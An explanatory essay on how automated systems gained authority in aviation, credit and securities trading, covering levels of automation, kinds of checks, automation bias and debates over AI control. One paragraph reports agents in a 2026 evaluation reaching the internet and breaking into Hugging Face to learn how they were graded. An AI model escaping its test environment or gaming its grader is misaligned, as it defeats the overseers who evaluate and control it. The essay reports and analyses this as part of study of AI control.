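# How automated systems gained authority in finance, aviation and credit, and whether the checks on them held

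## How three industries gave machines authority

Automation means that a machine does by itself a job that a person used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it in much the same way. Over about a century, aviation, consumer lending and securities trading each handed machines work that had depended on trained judgment, such as keeping an aircraft level or deciding who gets a loan. The first autopilots moved the aircraft's controls, though they could do little more than hold it steady, whereas the first credit scores were numbers on paper that a loan officer could ignore. By the 2010s, software in all three industries was acting on its own, in some cases faster than a person could follow.

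The central question in this history is what happens to the checks on a machine once it acts instead of only advising. A check is anything that restricts or corrects what the machine does, such as a spending limit, a pilot's off switch, a regulator's inspection or a rule that halts trading. The same question now arises for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, files and the web.

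The obvious check on an automated system is the person who used to do the job, but automation changes that person's work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". These operators answer for the result but step in mainly when something goes wrong. One of the main disputes is whether someone in that position is much of a check.

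### Authority and capability

A machine's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what it may do or decide without a person's prior approval. A bank may own a program that predicts default better than any of its loan officers and still use it only to print a number at the top of the file. Another bank may let a much cruder program reject applicants by itself, which gives that program more authority than the first even though it is less capable.

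Public descriptions of automation tend to confuse a machine's capability with its authority. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) criticises the scale that US regulators use for self-driving cars for this reason. Its levels run from "No Driving Automation" to "Full Driving Automation", names that refer only to what the car can do. Under the engineering standard behind the scale, a level reflects what the manufacturer intends the feature to do, and nobody has to measure its performance. A car's level is therefore weak evidence of its capability, and it doesn't show how well the driver can exercise the authority they still have.

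Authority is also separate from responsibility. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues treat ability, authority, responsibility and accountability as related but different concepts in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. If a bank's computer sends out refusals and a loan officer signs for the month's results, the officer is responsible for decisions she no longer has authority over.

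An advisory system's output takes effect only if a person accepts it, whereas the output of a system with operational control takes effect automatically unless someone stops it.

### Ten levels, and one loan application

The best-known attempt to grade the steps from advice to action came from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Murky water often gave an operator at the surface a poor view, and no robot of the 1970s could do an unfamiliar underwater job alone, but a computer could take over short parts of the work. In a system from Sheridan's laboratory at MIT, an operator could record the motions for taking a nut off a bolt, then press a button to have the arm repeat them until the nut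 came free. The operator could regain control of the arm by pulling on the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it all. Later authors reworded them slightly. To illustrate the later version, suppose someone applies for a $10,000 car loan. A program uses the applicant's record to compute a credit score, a number that ranks the risk of default. The score is 640, and the lender normally refuses applicants below 660.

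| Level | What the computer does | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An officer reads the file, decides and writes the letter |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | The screen lists approval, refusal, a smaller loan and a loan with a guarantor |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen leaves refusal and a smaller loan |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends refusal; the officer decides and writes the letter |
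| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer clicks "agree" and the computer sends the letter |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and the refusal appears in the officer's daily report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the refusal up |
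| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The officer hears only of refusals that the program flags |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | No officer has any part in it |

Levels 2 to 5 are advisory, and operational control begins at level 6. The same program may make the same recommendation at levels 5 and 6. If it recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer goes home early without responding, the application waits at level 5 but is refused at level 6.

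Many lenders would describe their practice as "the computer declines and a person may appeal", which belongs at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The human in that scale is the operator, and the scale does not include the people a decision affects. An appeal can be a real check, but the applicant has to start it, which means learning of the refusal, suspecting a mistake and having the time to pursue it.

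A lender can also use different levels for different loans. It can let the computer decide every loan under $5,000 and keep larger ones at level 4. The machine's authority then grows whenever a manager raises the threshold, even if the software stays the same.

### Four stages instead of one scale

A bare score doesn't fit the ten levels well, because showing an officer the number 640 neither lists options nor recommends one. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a version that handles this by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level for each stage instead of one overall.

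For the car loan, gathering means collecting the applicant's repayment record and proof of income. Analysis turns these into a score. The decision is to approve or refuse, and the action is to release the money or send a refusal letter. A bank might automate the gathering and analysis completely and leave the decision to an officer. A credit union might have an officer interview the applicant and type in the figures, then let a program decide. Judged by the decision alone, the bank has given its computer much less authority than the credit union has. But the bank's officer may know nothing about the applicant except what the program shows her, which would leave her little basis for rejecting the score even though she is free to do so.

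Aviation is similarly uneven. According to an article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, autopilots had been in cockpits for many years when air traffic controllers were only starting to get decision aids, at levels 2 to 5.

Schemes of this kind have critics, including, to some extent, Sheridan himself. Canellas and Haga quote him as writing in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and he gave the self-driving categories as an example of levels that do not suit their setting. Canellas and Haga themselves object that a list of who does what hides how much the person and the machine depend on each other. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the person the remaining tasks, which may not add up to a job that anyone can do well. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with an earlier critic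 that such models may describe operators of complex systems poorly, leaving a gap between what the models predict and what people do.

These are good reasons not to use the levels to predict how well an operator will perform. They matter less when the levels are used to describe who may act without whose approval, which is what changed in lending, flying and trading.

### Four kinds of check

Even for that purpose, the ten levels leave a lot out. Two lenders could both operate at level 7 even if one lender's program may lend no more than $2,000 to anybody and the other's has no limit. The levels describe what the operator can do or find out, and operators are only one of four kinds of check that recur in the three industries.

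An authority limit is a fixed bound, built into a system, on how far, how often or how fast it may act, such as a maximum loan or a maximum number of orders per second. It works at the machine's speed and does not depend on anyone's attention, but it covers only the quantities its designers thought to bound. Envelope protection is a related check that limits the pilot instead of the machine. This flight-control software stops or resists commands that would take an aircraft outside safe limits, so it gives the machine authority while making the flight safer.

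Human override is a person's power to cancel or replace what the system does. For it to work, the person must notice the problem, have time to act and know enough to do better, and the system must carry out the person's decision. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) apply that last condition to a diagnostic program. A doctor who disputes its conclusion must be able to change the result, and the changed result must be the one that takes effect. They would also base a machine's authority on the level of risk. Routine work such as data entry could run without people, content moderation would need human supervision, and in surgery or weapons the machine would only support a human decision. The rule is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what counts as routine, and a $10,000 loan that is minor to a bank may be important to the applicant.

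Outside review takes place before a system goes into use, as when an aviation regulator certifies a new aircraft or a bank supervisor asks for evidence that a scoring model predicts default. Reviewers may find faults that the maker missed or did not want to look for. But they rely heavily on what the maker tells them, and they judge the system as it stands at the time. If the maker later lets the system do more and nobody repeats the review, the system operates under an approval given to an earlier version.

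An automatic halt stops an activity when a measurement passes a set limit. The standard example is the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move by a set amount. A lender could similarly suspend automatic approvals when the rate of early missed payments rises above a set level. A halt doesn't require anyone to diagnose the problem first, which is valuable when events move too fast to understand. But it usually comes after some of the damage. It also suits only activities that can safely stop, so it works for a stock exchange, which can close for fifteen minutes, but not for an aircraft in flight.

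### The main dates

| Year | Industry | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Aviation | Lawrence Sperry demonstrates a gyroscopic autopilot in France |
| 1956 | Credit | Fair, Isaac and Company, later the maker of the FICO credit score, opens for business |
| 1965 | Aviation | An airliner with passengers aboard makes an automatic touchdown for the first time |
| 1974 | Credit | The US Congress passes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
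| 1976 | Trading | The New York Stock Exchange begins to route orders electronically |
| 1987 | Trading | US share prices fall by more than a fifth on 19 October |
| 1988 | Trading | US exchanges adopt market-wide circuit breakers |
| 1988 | Aviation | The Airbus A320 enters service with fly-by-wire, in which computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces |
| 1989 | Credit | The general-purpose FICO score goes on sale |
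| 1995 | Credit | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest US buyers of mortgages, launch automated underwriting systems, which return a recommendation on each application |
| 2008 | Credit | The US government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| 2010 | Trading | The "flash crash" hits US markets on 6 May; new controls on brokers' access to markets follow in November |
| 2012 | Trading | Faulty software at the broker Knight Capital floods the market with orders on 1 August |
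| 2014 | Credit | A US rule that mortgage lenders must assess borrowers' ability to repay takes effect |
| 2017 | Aviation | The Boeing 737 MAX enters service |
| 2018–2019 | Aviation | Two 737 MAX crashes kill 346 people |
| 2020 | Aviation | The US regulator clears the 737 MAX to fly again |

Several of the safeguards in this list came soon after a failure. But a chronology tends to make checks look more reactive than they were, because it is built from dated events such as crashes and new rules, and seldom includes a limit that worked without incident for thirty years.

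### Three readings of the record

One reading of this history is that machines gained authority slowly and the limits on it mostly held. Another is that the checks weakened unnoticed, as people fell into following the machine (psychologists call this automation bias) and firms loosened limits that cost them business. A third is that industries built serious checks only after disasters, a habit that aviation calls "tombstone design", according to Canellas and Haga.

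All three readings could be true of different checks in the same industry. Telling them apart requires knowing whether a check existed before the failure it might have prevented, and whether it still worked when the failure came. Each of the later cases tests one point on which the readings differ. Credit scoring bears on whether a loan officer's discretion meant much once a score was available, and mortgage underwriting on whether lending limits stayed the same during a boom. Fly-by-wire bears on how far a pilot can still overrule the computer. MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down, tests whether the reviewers understood how much authority they were approving. Air traffic control, where computers still mostly advise, tests whether authority has to grow at all. The 1987 crash bears on whether exchanges had any means of halting a fall before they needed one, and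 the trading failures from 2010 onwards on whether the halts introduced after that crash were any use against much faster machines.

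## The view that authority grew slowly and its limits held

The fullest recent defence of the claim that machines gained authority slowly, within limits that mostly held, is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay is about AI, but much of its evidence comes from older technologies such as factory electricity, cars and aviation. Its term "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. They reject the idea that a sufficiently capable machine will inevitably end up in control. They argue that people decide how a technology is adopted, and that people adopt it slowly in dangerous work.

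### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that AI systems will probably keep growing more capable. People who fear losing control of AI usually think this growth will give systems power, and that power will lead to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from gaining much power. Those who doubt that anyone can do this concentrate on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend, so that even a powerful system would do no harm.

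A lender's cap on automatic loans still applies when the lender installs a better program, so the program doesn't gain power just by becoming more capable. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after the essay, made this point central when it restated the thesis in September 2025. It argued that many of the limits on a system are, and should be, outside it. A system can't remove such a limit by improving its own design, just as a better autopilot can't issue its own safety certificate.

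Power in this sense is broader than authority, because a program that breaks into a computer gains power without permission. The difference hardly mattered for autopilots and credit scores, which could not act outside their one job. It matters for AI agents, and for them the thesis holds only if people are reluctant to grant power and outside limits are strong enough to stop a system from taking it.

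### Why dangerous work changes slowly

In earlier work with colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, which adds up a few weighted facts about a person. A reviewer can see how a regression reached its result. Newer methods are harder to check before use, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as a major reason why these fields take decades to adopt them.

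One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. The example shows why caution makes sense, but it is poor evidence that people were cautious, because the tool was already in wide use when outside researchers measured its poor performance.

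Driverless cars are better evidence for this view. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call the obstacle a gap between capability and reliability. A system may do a job well on average and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with a co-author, proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

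If systems become reliable slowly, they are likely to gain authority slowly too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system in minor jobs before trusting it with serious ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology. It is an extreme case of slow change, though the newsletter cites it as a costly failure to modernise.

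### Control without constant supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect little benefit from requiring a person to approve every action. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without scrutiny or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer checks that let the machine do routine work without such approval, and they take many of them from older branches of engineering.

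Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Under "least privilege", a rule from computer security, the agent gets only the access the job requires. It can read invoices and send payments from one account, but it can't change a supplier's bank details. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total passes $50,000. If the agent can't read an invoice, a fail-safe holds the payment so the agent doesn't guess. Each payment waits a day before leaving the account so that a clerk can cancel mistakes, and auditors check a sample every quarter. Nobody has to approve each payment, yet the agent can do much less damage than it could with full access to the company's bank. A false invoice for $900 from an approved supplier might still get through.

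Some work is too fast for people to supervise in any detail. In a nuclear reactor, the paper's example, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Securities trading is a harder case for the paper's argument. The paper cites the flash crash of 2010 as evidence that regulators can respond to new dangers, because new curbs on trading followed it. But since the curbs came after the crash, they are at least as good evidence for the rival view that industries build checks only after disasters.

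### Mindell's evidence from extreme environments

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, reached a similar conclusion by studying machines in settings where full autonomy would seem most useful. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) covers submersibles, aviation, Predator drones and Mars rovers, according to Publishers Weekly. He argues that machines in these settings work through close cooperation with people, and that full autonomy is a myth.

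*Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), a book extract, describes Jason, an undersea robot at the laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, that Mindell joined in 1988. A cable tied Jason to its ship, and the robot carried only enough computing power for jobs such as switching lights and thrusters. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship controlled it. A pilot, an engineer and a navigator sat at screens in a control van on deck, with the chief scientist behind the pilot directing the dive. The navigator could move the ship a few metres with one click.

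Hathaway's review *Our Robots, Ourselves* quotes Mindell's general claim that automation changes the kind of human involvement a job needs without eliminating it. In a later interview, Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics*, Mindell observed that drones take hundreds of people to operate. He also applied the argument to cars. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century* reports his view that the idea of a car whose owner can nap on the way is left over from the last century.

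Jason is good evidence that people and machines can share control for a long time. It is weaker evidence that anyone deliberately restricted the machine, since it had little computing power on board and the scientists on deck wanted to feel present on the seafloor. Self-driving cars also partly contradict Mindell's view. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project he criticised, now carries passengers without a driver, although its staff still help the cars remotely. Mindell's cases show that people stay involved, but not that they stay effective or that sharing control guarantees safety. A description of his book in the Iowa City Public Library catalogue mentions Air France 447, the airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009, and raises the question of how its pilots had become so dependent on computers.

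### The business case for control

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will want to control AI for commercial reasons. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They believe safety helped cause the differences in success among four developers of driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they leave its outcome open.

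Four firms are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence. The comparison therefore supports relying on markets that regulators police, which is close to the paper's position that safety rules should fill whatever gaps the market leaves. The paper also lists industries where firms competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger, so companies could leave others to bear the harm until regulation stopped them.

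Social media is the authors' main example of a market that still fails in this way, because social harms are hard to trace to the software that chooses what people see. On their account, a firm has a strong incentive to keep control when failures are visible and somebody quickly takes the blame. An air crash meets those conditions, but a mortgage that fails three years after a computer approved it may not, especially if the lender has since sold it.

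In the more recent *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) favour teams of people and AI, much as Mindell does. They argue that too much AI research aims to automate labour completely, and they partly blame economic incentives. Because this argument is about the direction of research, it doesn't contradict the earlier claim that unreliable products fail, but it does weaken the earlier prediction that market forces would be the main reason for keeping people in control.

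### The argument in steps

The case for this view comes down to four premises:

1. A machine affects the world mainly through the authority that people give it, however capable it is.
2. In dangerous work, people extend that authority gradually, after the machine has proved reliable in less dangerous jobs.
3. Checks that don't need constant human attention can keep the machine within its authority.
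4. Firms that lose control of their machines lose money, customers or licences, so they have reason to keep the checks.

If all four are true, authority should grow no faster than people's ability to control it, and the limits should hold.

In lending, aviation and trading, the argument works only if the limits came before the failures and actually restricted what the systems did. A $1 million cap on automatic loans doesn't restrict lending at a bank whose largest loan is $200,000, and a lower cap doesn't either if managers waive it whenever an application exceeds it. The people who could loosen a limit must also have had good reason to leave it alone, especially in prosperous years, when the last failure was long ago and a looser limit would bring in business. A decade without failures isn't enough evidence by itself that a limit works, because nothing may have tested it in that time.

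### Slow adoption and effective control

The main objection is that slow adoption gives people time to build checks but doesn't ensure that they build them. A bank could spend twenty years handing its lending over to a program and drop one human review every year. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk.

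Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant one claim to prove the other. In their September 2025 restatement, they said slow adoption is their reason for expecting gradual economic effects, while their case for safety is that people can control AI without first aligning it, which "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute published their response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but was far more worried about the risks. They conceded that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Protection against misuse has to come from better defences, in which they say governments have invested too little.

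The reply is logically sound, but it understates how much the original essay relied on slow adoption for safety. The essay described the safety-related limits on adoption as extremely strong, predicted that machines would prove themselves in minor jobs first, and named very rapid adoption as one reason regulation might fail. Without slow adoption, the safety case depends on the control techniques and on whether firms use them.

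In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor judge that known methods would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They sound less confident than they did a year earlier. They write that control is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only with investment in research, in usable tools and in organisational changes that get companies to adopt those tools. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they remain cautiously optimistic, given the right investment and policy.

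The incident also fits badly with the claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy a system, because these agents did their damage during testing. The authors could answer that an agent with working tools is in effect already deployed, but then a company's testing rules would need as much scrutiny as its products. In the 2025 restatement they described their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and admitted that it might be wrong altogether, and that this was more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. A company that ignores good advice is evidence against the prediction that companies will follow it, though not against the advice itself. The older industries therefore support the prediction only if people there used the good checks available to them.

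## The view that checks wore away unnoticed

The case for gradual, well-controlled automation depends on people continuing to use their checks. On a second view of the same history, a check can stop working while every rule about it stays in force. Loan officers still have the right to reject a score and pilots still have an off switch, but they use these powers less and less, and after some years they may no longer be able to use them well.

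### How a check wears away

The process starts with an automated system that is usually right. A loan officer, for example, reads every file behind a program's recommendations and nearly always agrees with them, so she begins to skim the easy files, and then most of them. Her skill fades because she rarely works through a hard case from start to finish, and newer colleagues never acquire it. Her manager sees that the officers change very few recommendations, so he gives each of them more files and doesn't replace those who leave. The officer can still overrule the program, and the lender can truthfully tell a regulator that a person signs off every decision, but she no longer has the time or the practice to judge the files herself.

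*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes this last stage. It quotes other researchers' warning that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. It adds that some people may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

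A hypothetical example shows why a manager could miss the change. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 recommendations a day and 1% of them are wrong, or 500 in a 250-day working year. A proper check takes six minutes and catches nine errors in ten. She checks a random sample of the recommendations and accepts the rest unread.

| Share of files checked | Time needed per day | Errors caught per year | Errors let through per year | Recommendations accepted |
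|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 hours | 450 | 50 | 99.10% |
| 40% | 8 hours | 180 | 320 | 99.64% |
| 10% | 2 hours | 45 | 455 | 99.91% |
| 2% | 24 minutes | 9 | 491 | 99.98% |

If a lender hires only one reviewer for this job, more than half of the files go unchecked, however hard she works. If the share she really checks then falls from 40% to 2%, the acceptance rate hardly moves. Her corrections fall from 180 a year to nine, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the program has improved. To see that it hasn't, he would have to look only at the files she really checked, because she still finds errors in about 0.9% of those.

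### Bainbridge on watching machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why people are bad at supervising machines. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators watch a process that runs itself. She observed that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually include handling emergencies.

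Human monitoring can fail partly because attention lapses. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log, which doesn't help much if they copy down the readings without taking them in.

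Loss of skill is a slower problem. An operator who has only watched for years is out of practice when he has to take over, as pilots can be after long reliance on the autopilot. He also takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. If she was right, a check could work well for twenty years and then fail as the older staff retired, even if the machine and the rules stayed the same.

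Bainbridge pointed out that a firm installs a computer because it makes some decision better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. She called this "an impossible task". At best the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. A loan officer might notice that a program had refused a wealthy applicant with a perfect record, but could hardly tell that it gave slightly too much weight to the age of a bank account.

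Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. That spending is hard to defend, since years of success make the training look unnecessary.

The half-hour limit applies to someone watching for a rare event, but less well to a reviewer who has to open a new file every few minutes. She is more likely to struggle because she has too little time and has to check a program that uses more information than she has.

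### Relying too much and too little

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises this research and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise use their override to switch the process to manual. Anyone who argues that checks wear away must therefore explain why misuse would outweigh disuse over time, beyond the general claim that people defer to computers.

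One explanation is known as the control problem. It holds that people watch a poor machine closely because it often fails, and that a nearly perfect machine makes too few mistakes for inattention to matter much. The danger comes from machines in between, which work well enough that people trust them but still make mistakes that need catching. A machine that improves from poor to good can therefore become more dangerous for a while, as its supervisors relax faster than its errors disappear.

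The researchers who made this argument about decision software in 2019 doubted that training could cure the problem, which seems to affect experts as much as novices. They recommended splitting a job into parts. In high-stakes work, they said, a machine should take over a part only if it is clearly better at it than a skilled person, and people should have real work to do on the rest. They also pointed to a case in Washington, D.C., where officials used a risk-assessment system for 14 years before anyone challenged it successfully in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, blamed a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system. The case shows how long officials can rely on a tool that nobody has properly vetted, but it doesn't show that an earlier check had worn away.

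### The experiments

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss what the machine misses, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the computer could be wrong but said the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, whereas those without a computer missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

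Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with the same design and matching figures. The students faced 100 events, of which the computer handled 88 correctly, missed six and got six wrong. Students with the computer did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the computer handled correctly and about six fewer on the other twelve.

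On average, these students underrated the computer, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so the errors may have come less from believing the computer was perfect than from feeling that they were no longer responsible for watching the gauges.

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member had no measurable effect on either kind of error, which is discouraging for any firm that hopes to repair a weak review by adding a second signature. Telling students that they must verify the computer's directives made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training,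 but they missed as many unannounced events.

Pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another team's study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

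Recent experiments with AI advice give a more mixed picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. These rates are far below Skitka's 65%, but unlike Skitka's experiment, this one asked people to decide before they saw a recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* notes is a way to reduce over-reliance. Many workplaces show the recommendation first. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission.

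Workload seems to matter too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, found that the AI influenced people's final judgments more when they were under time pressure. More experienced participants were less swayed, though they may also have ignored some good advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. Both findings suggest that giving reviewers more files also makes them more likely to defer to the system.

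### From the laboratory to trained staff

The experiments show that people can stop looking within an hour. They can't show skills fading or managers cutting staff, which take years, so they don't show a check wearing away.

Experiments on students are also an uncertain guide to how trained staff behave. Professionals should be more careful, because a pilot who misses an event could die and a loan officer could lose her job, while a student loses nothing. But professionals who almost never see a failure may watch less closely than the students did. Skitka's computer failed on 12 events out of 100, and a certified cockpit system fails far less often. The engine-fire test suggests that training doesn't remove the bias, though the cadets' results suggest that training, or the selection of people who receive it, can weaken one form of it. To show that checks wore away, someone would need to measure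 how well the same organisation's reviewers caught errors at two different dates.

### The same process across a society

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes and purchases. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

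Suppose a state collects most of its taxes from highly automated firms and uses AI for most of its administration and policing. Citizens can still vote, but a strike or a refusal to cooperate would now do the government little harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states in this direction, because those that keep people in slower or costlier roles fall behind. They also expect people's loss of influence in one area to speed up losses in others, for instance when automated firms use their wealth to influence the law. All of this could happen without a sudden takeover or an AI system that seeks power.

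Unlike automation bias, which is a failure of attention, this is a loss of bargaining power and could happen even if every reviewer read every file. It may also be harder to reverse. A bank can retrain inattentive reviewers, but a society whose institutions no longer depend on its members has no higher authority that could step in. The argument is a forecast, and the history of autopilots and credit scores can support only part of it, because those systems took over particular tasks while banks and airlines still depended on staff and customers.

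In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that imperial China offers a closer parallel. Emperors kept the final decision but couldn't read everything, so power passed to those who chose which reports reached them. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who started as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu argues that an AI system that finds documents, ranks them and drafts the memo now holds the same position. He also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that AI failures are less publicly visible where the state is more capable and more digital. Officials in those states may absorb failures out of public view, or there may be fewer failures. The comparison doesn't directly measure how often officials overrule a machine.

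### When following the machine is right

A natural objection is that people check less because checking has become less useful, and that they are often right to do so. Suppose the reviewer with 200 files a day would get 5% of them wrong if she decided alone, the program would get 1% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about twelve files a day, and the program would be right about ten of them. If she overruled it every time they disagreed, wrong decisions would rise from two a day to ten.

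Some evidence from medicine supports this reply. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two randomised trials in which doctors using AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. It also cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. Deference can help or harm depending on how good the advice is, so one can conclude little from the amount of deference alone. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly warn that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make these errors and lead to the wrong remedy.

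A better test is what would happen if the machine got worse. Reliance is justified if someone has evidence that the machine does better without a person's corrections, and would notice in time if that stopped being true. A check has eroded if the organisation still counts on a person who would go on agreeing with a worse machine. If a lender openly decides to run its program without a reviewer and protects itself with loan limits and audits instead, that isn't erosion, because it no longer counts on the reviewer as a check.

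A lender could run this test by slipping 50 wrong recommendations into the reviewer's files. She would catch about 45 if she checked every file and about one if she checked 2% of them. Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a system when someone artificially increases its failures, so a safer method is to have a second officer decide a random sample of files without seeing the program's answers. Few past organisations left such results. Historians more often have counts of overruled recommendations, which could fall either because the machine improved or because reviewers stopped paying attention. The count becomes informative when the machine is known to have got worse, for example because lending conditions changed and its forecasts of default began to fail. If reviewers had the information to see this and still overruled the machine no more often than before, the check had probably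 worn away.

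## The view that checks are built only after disasters

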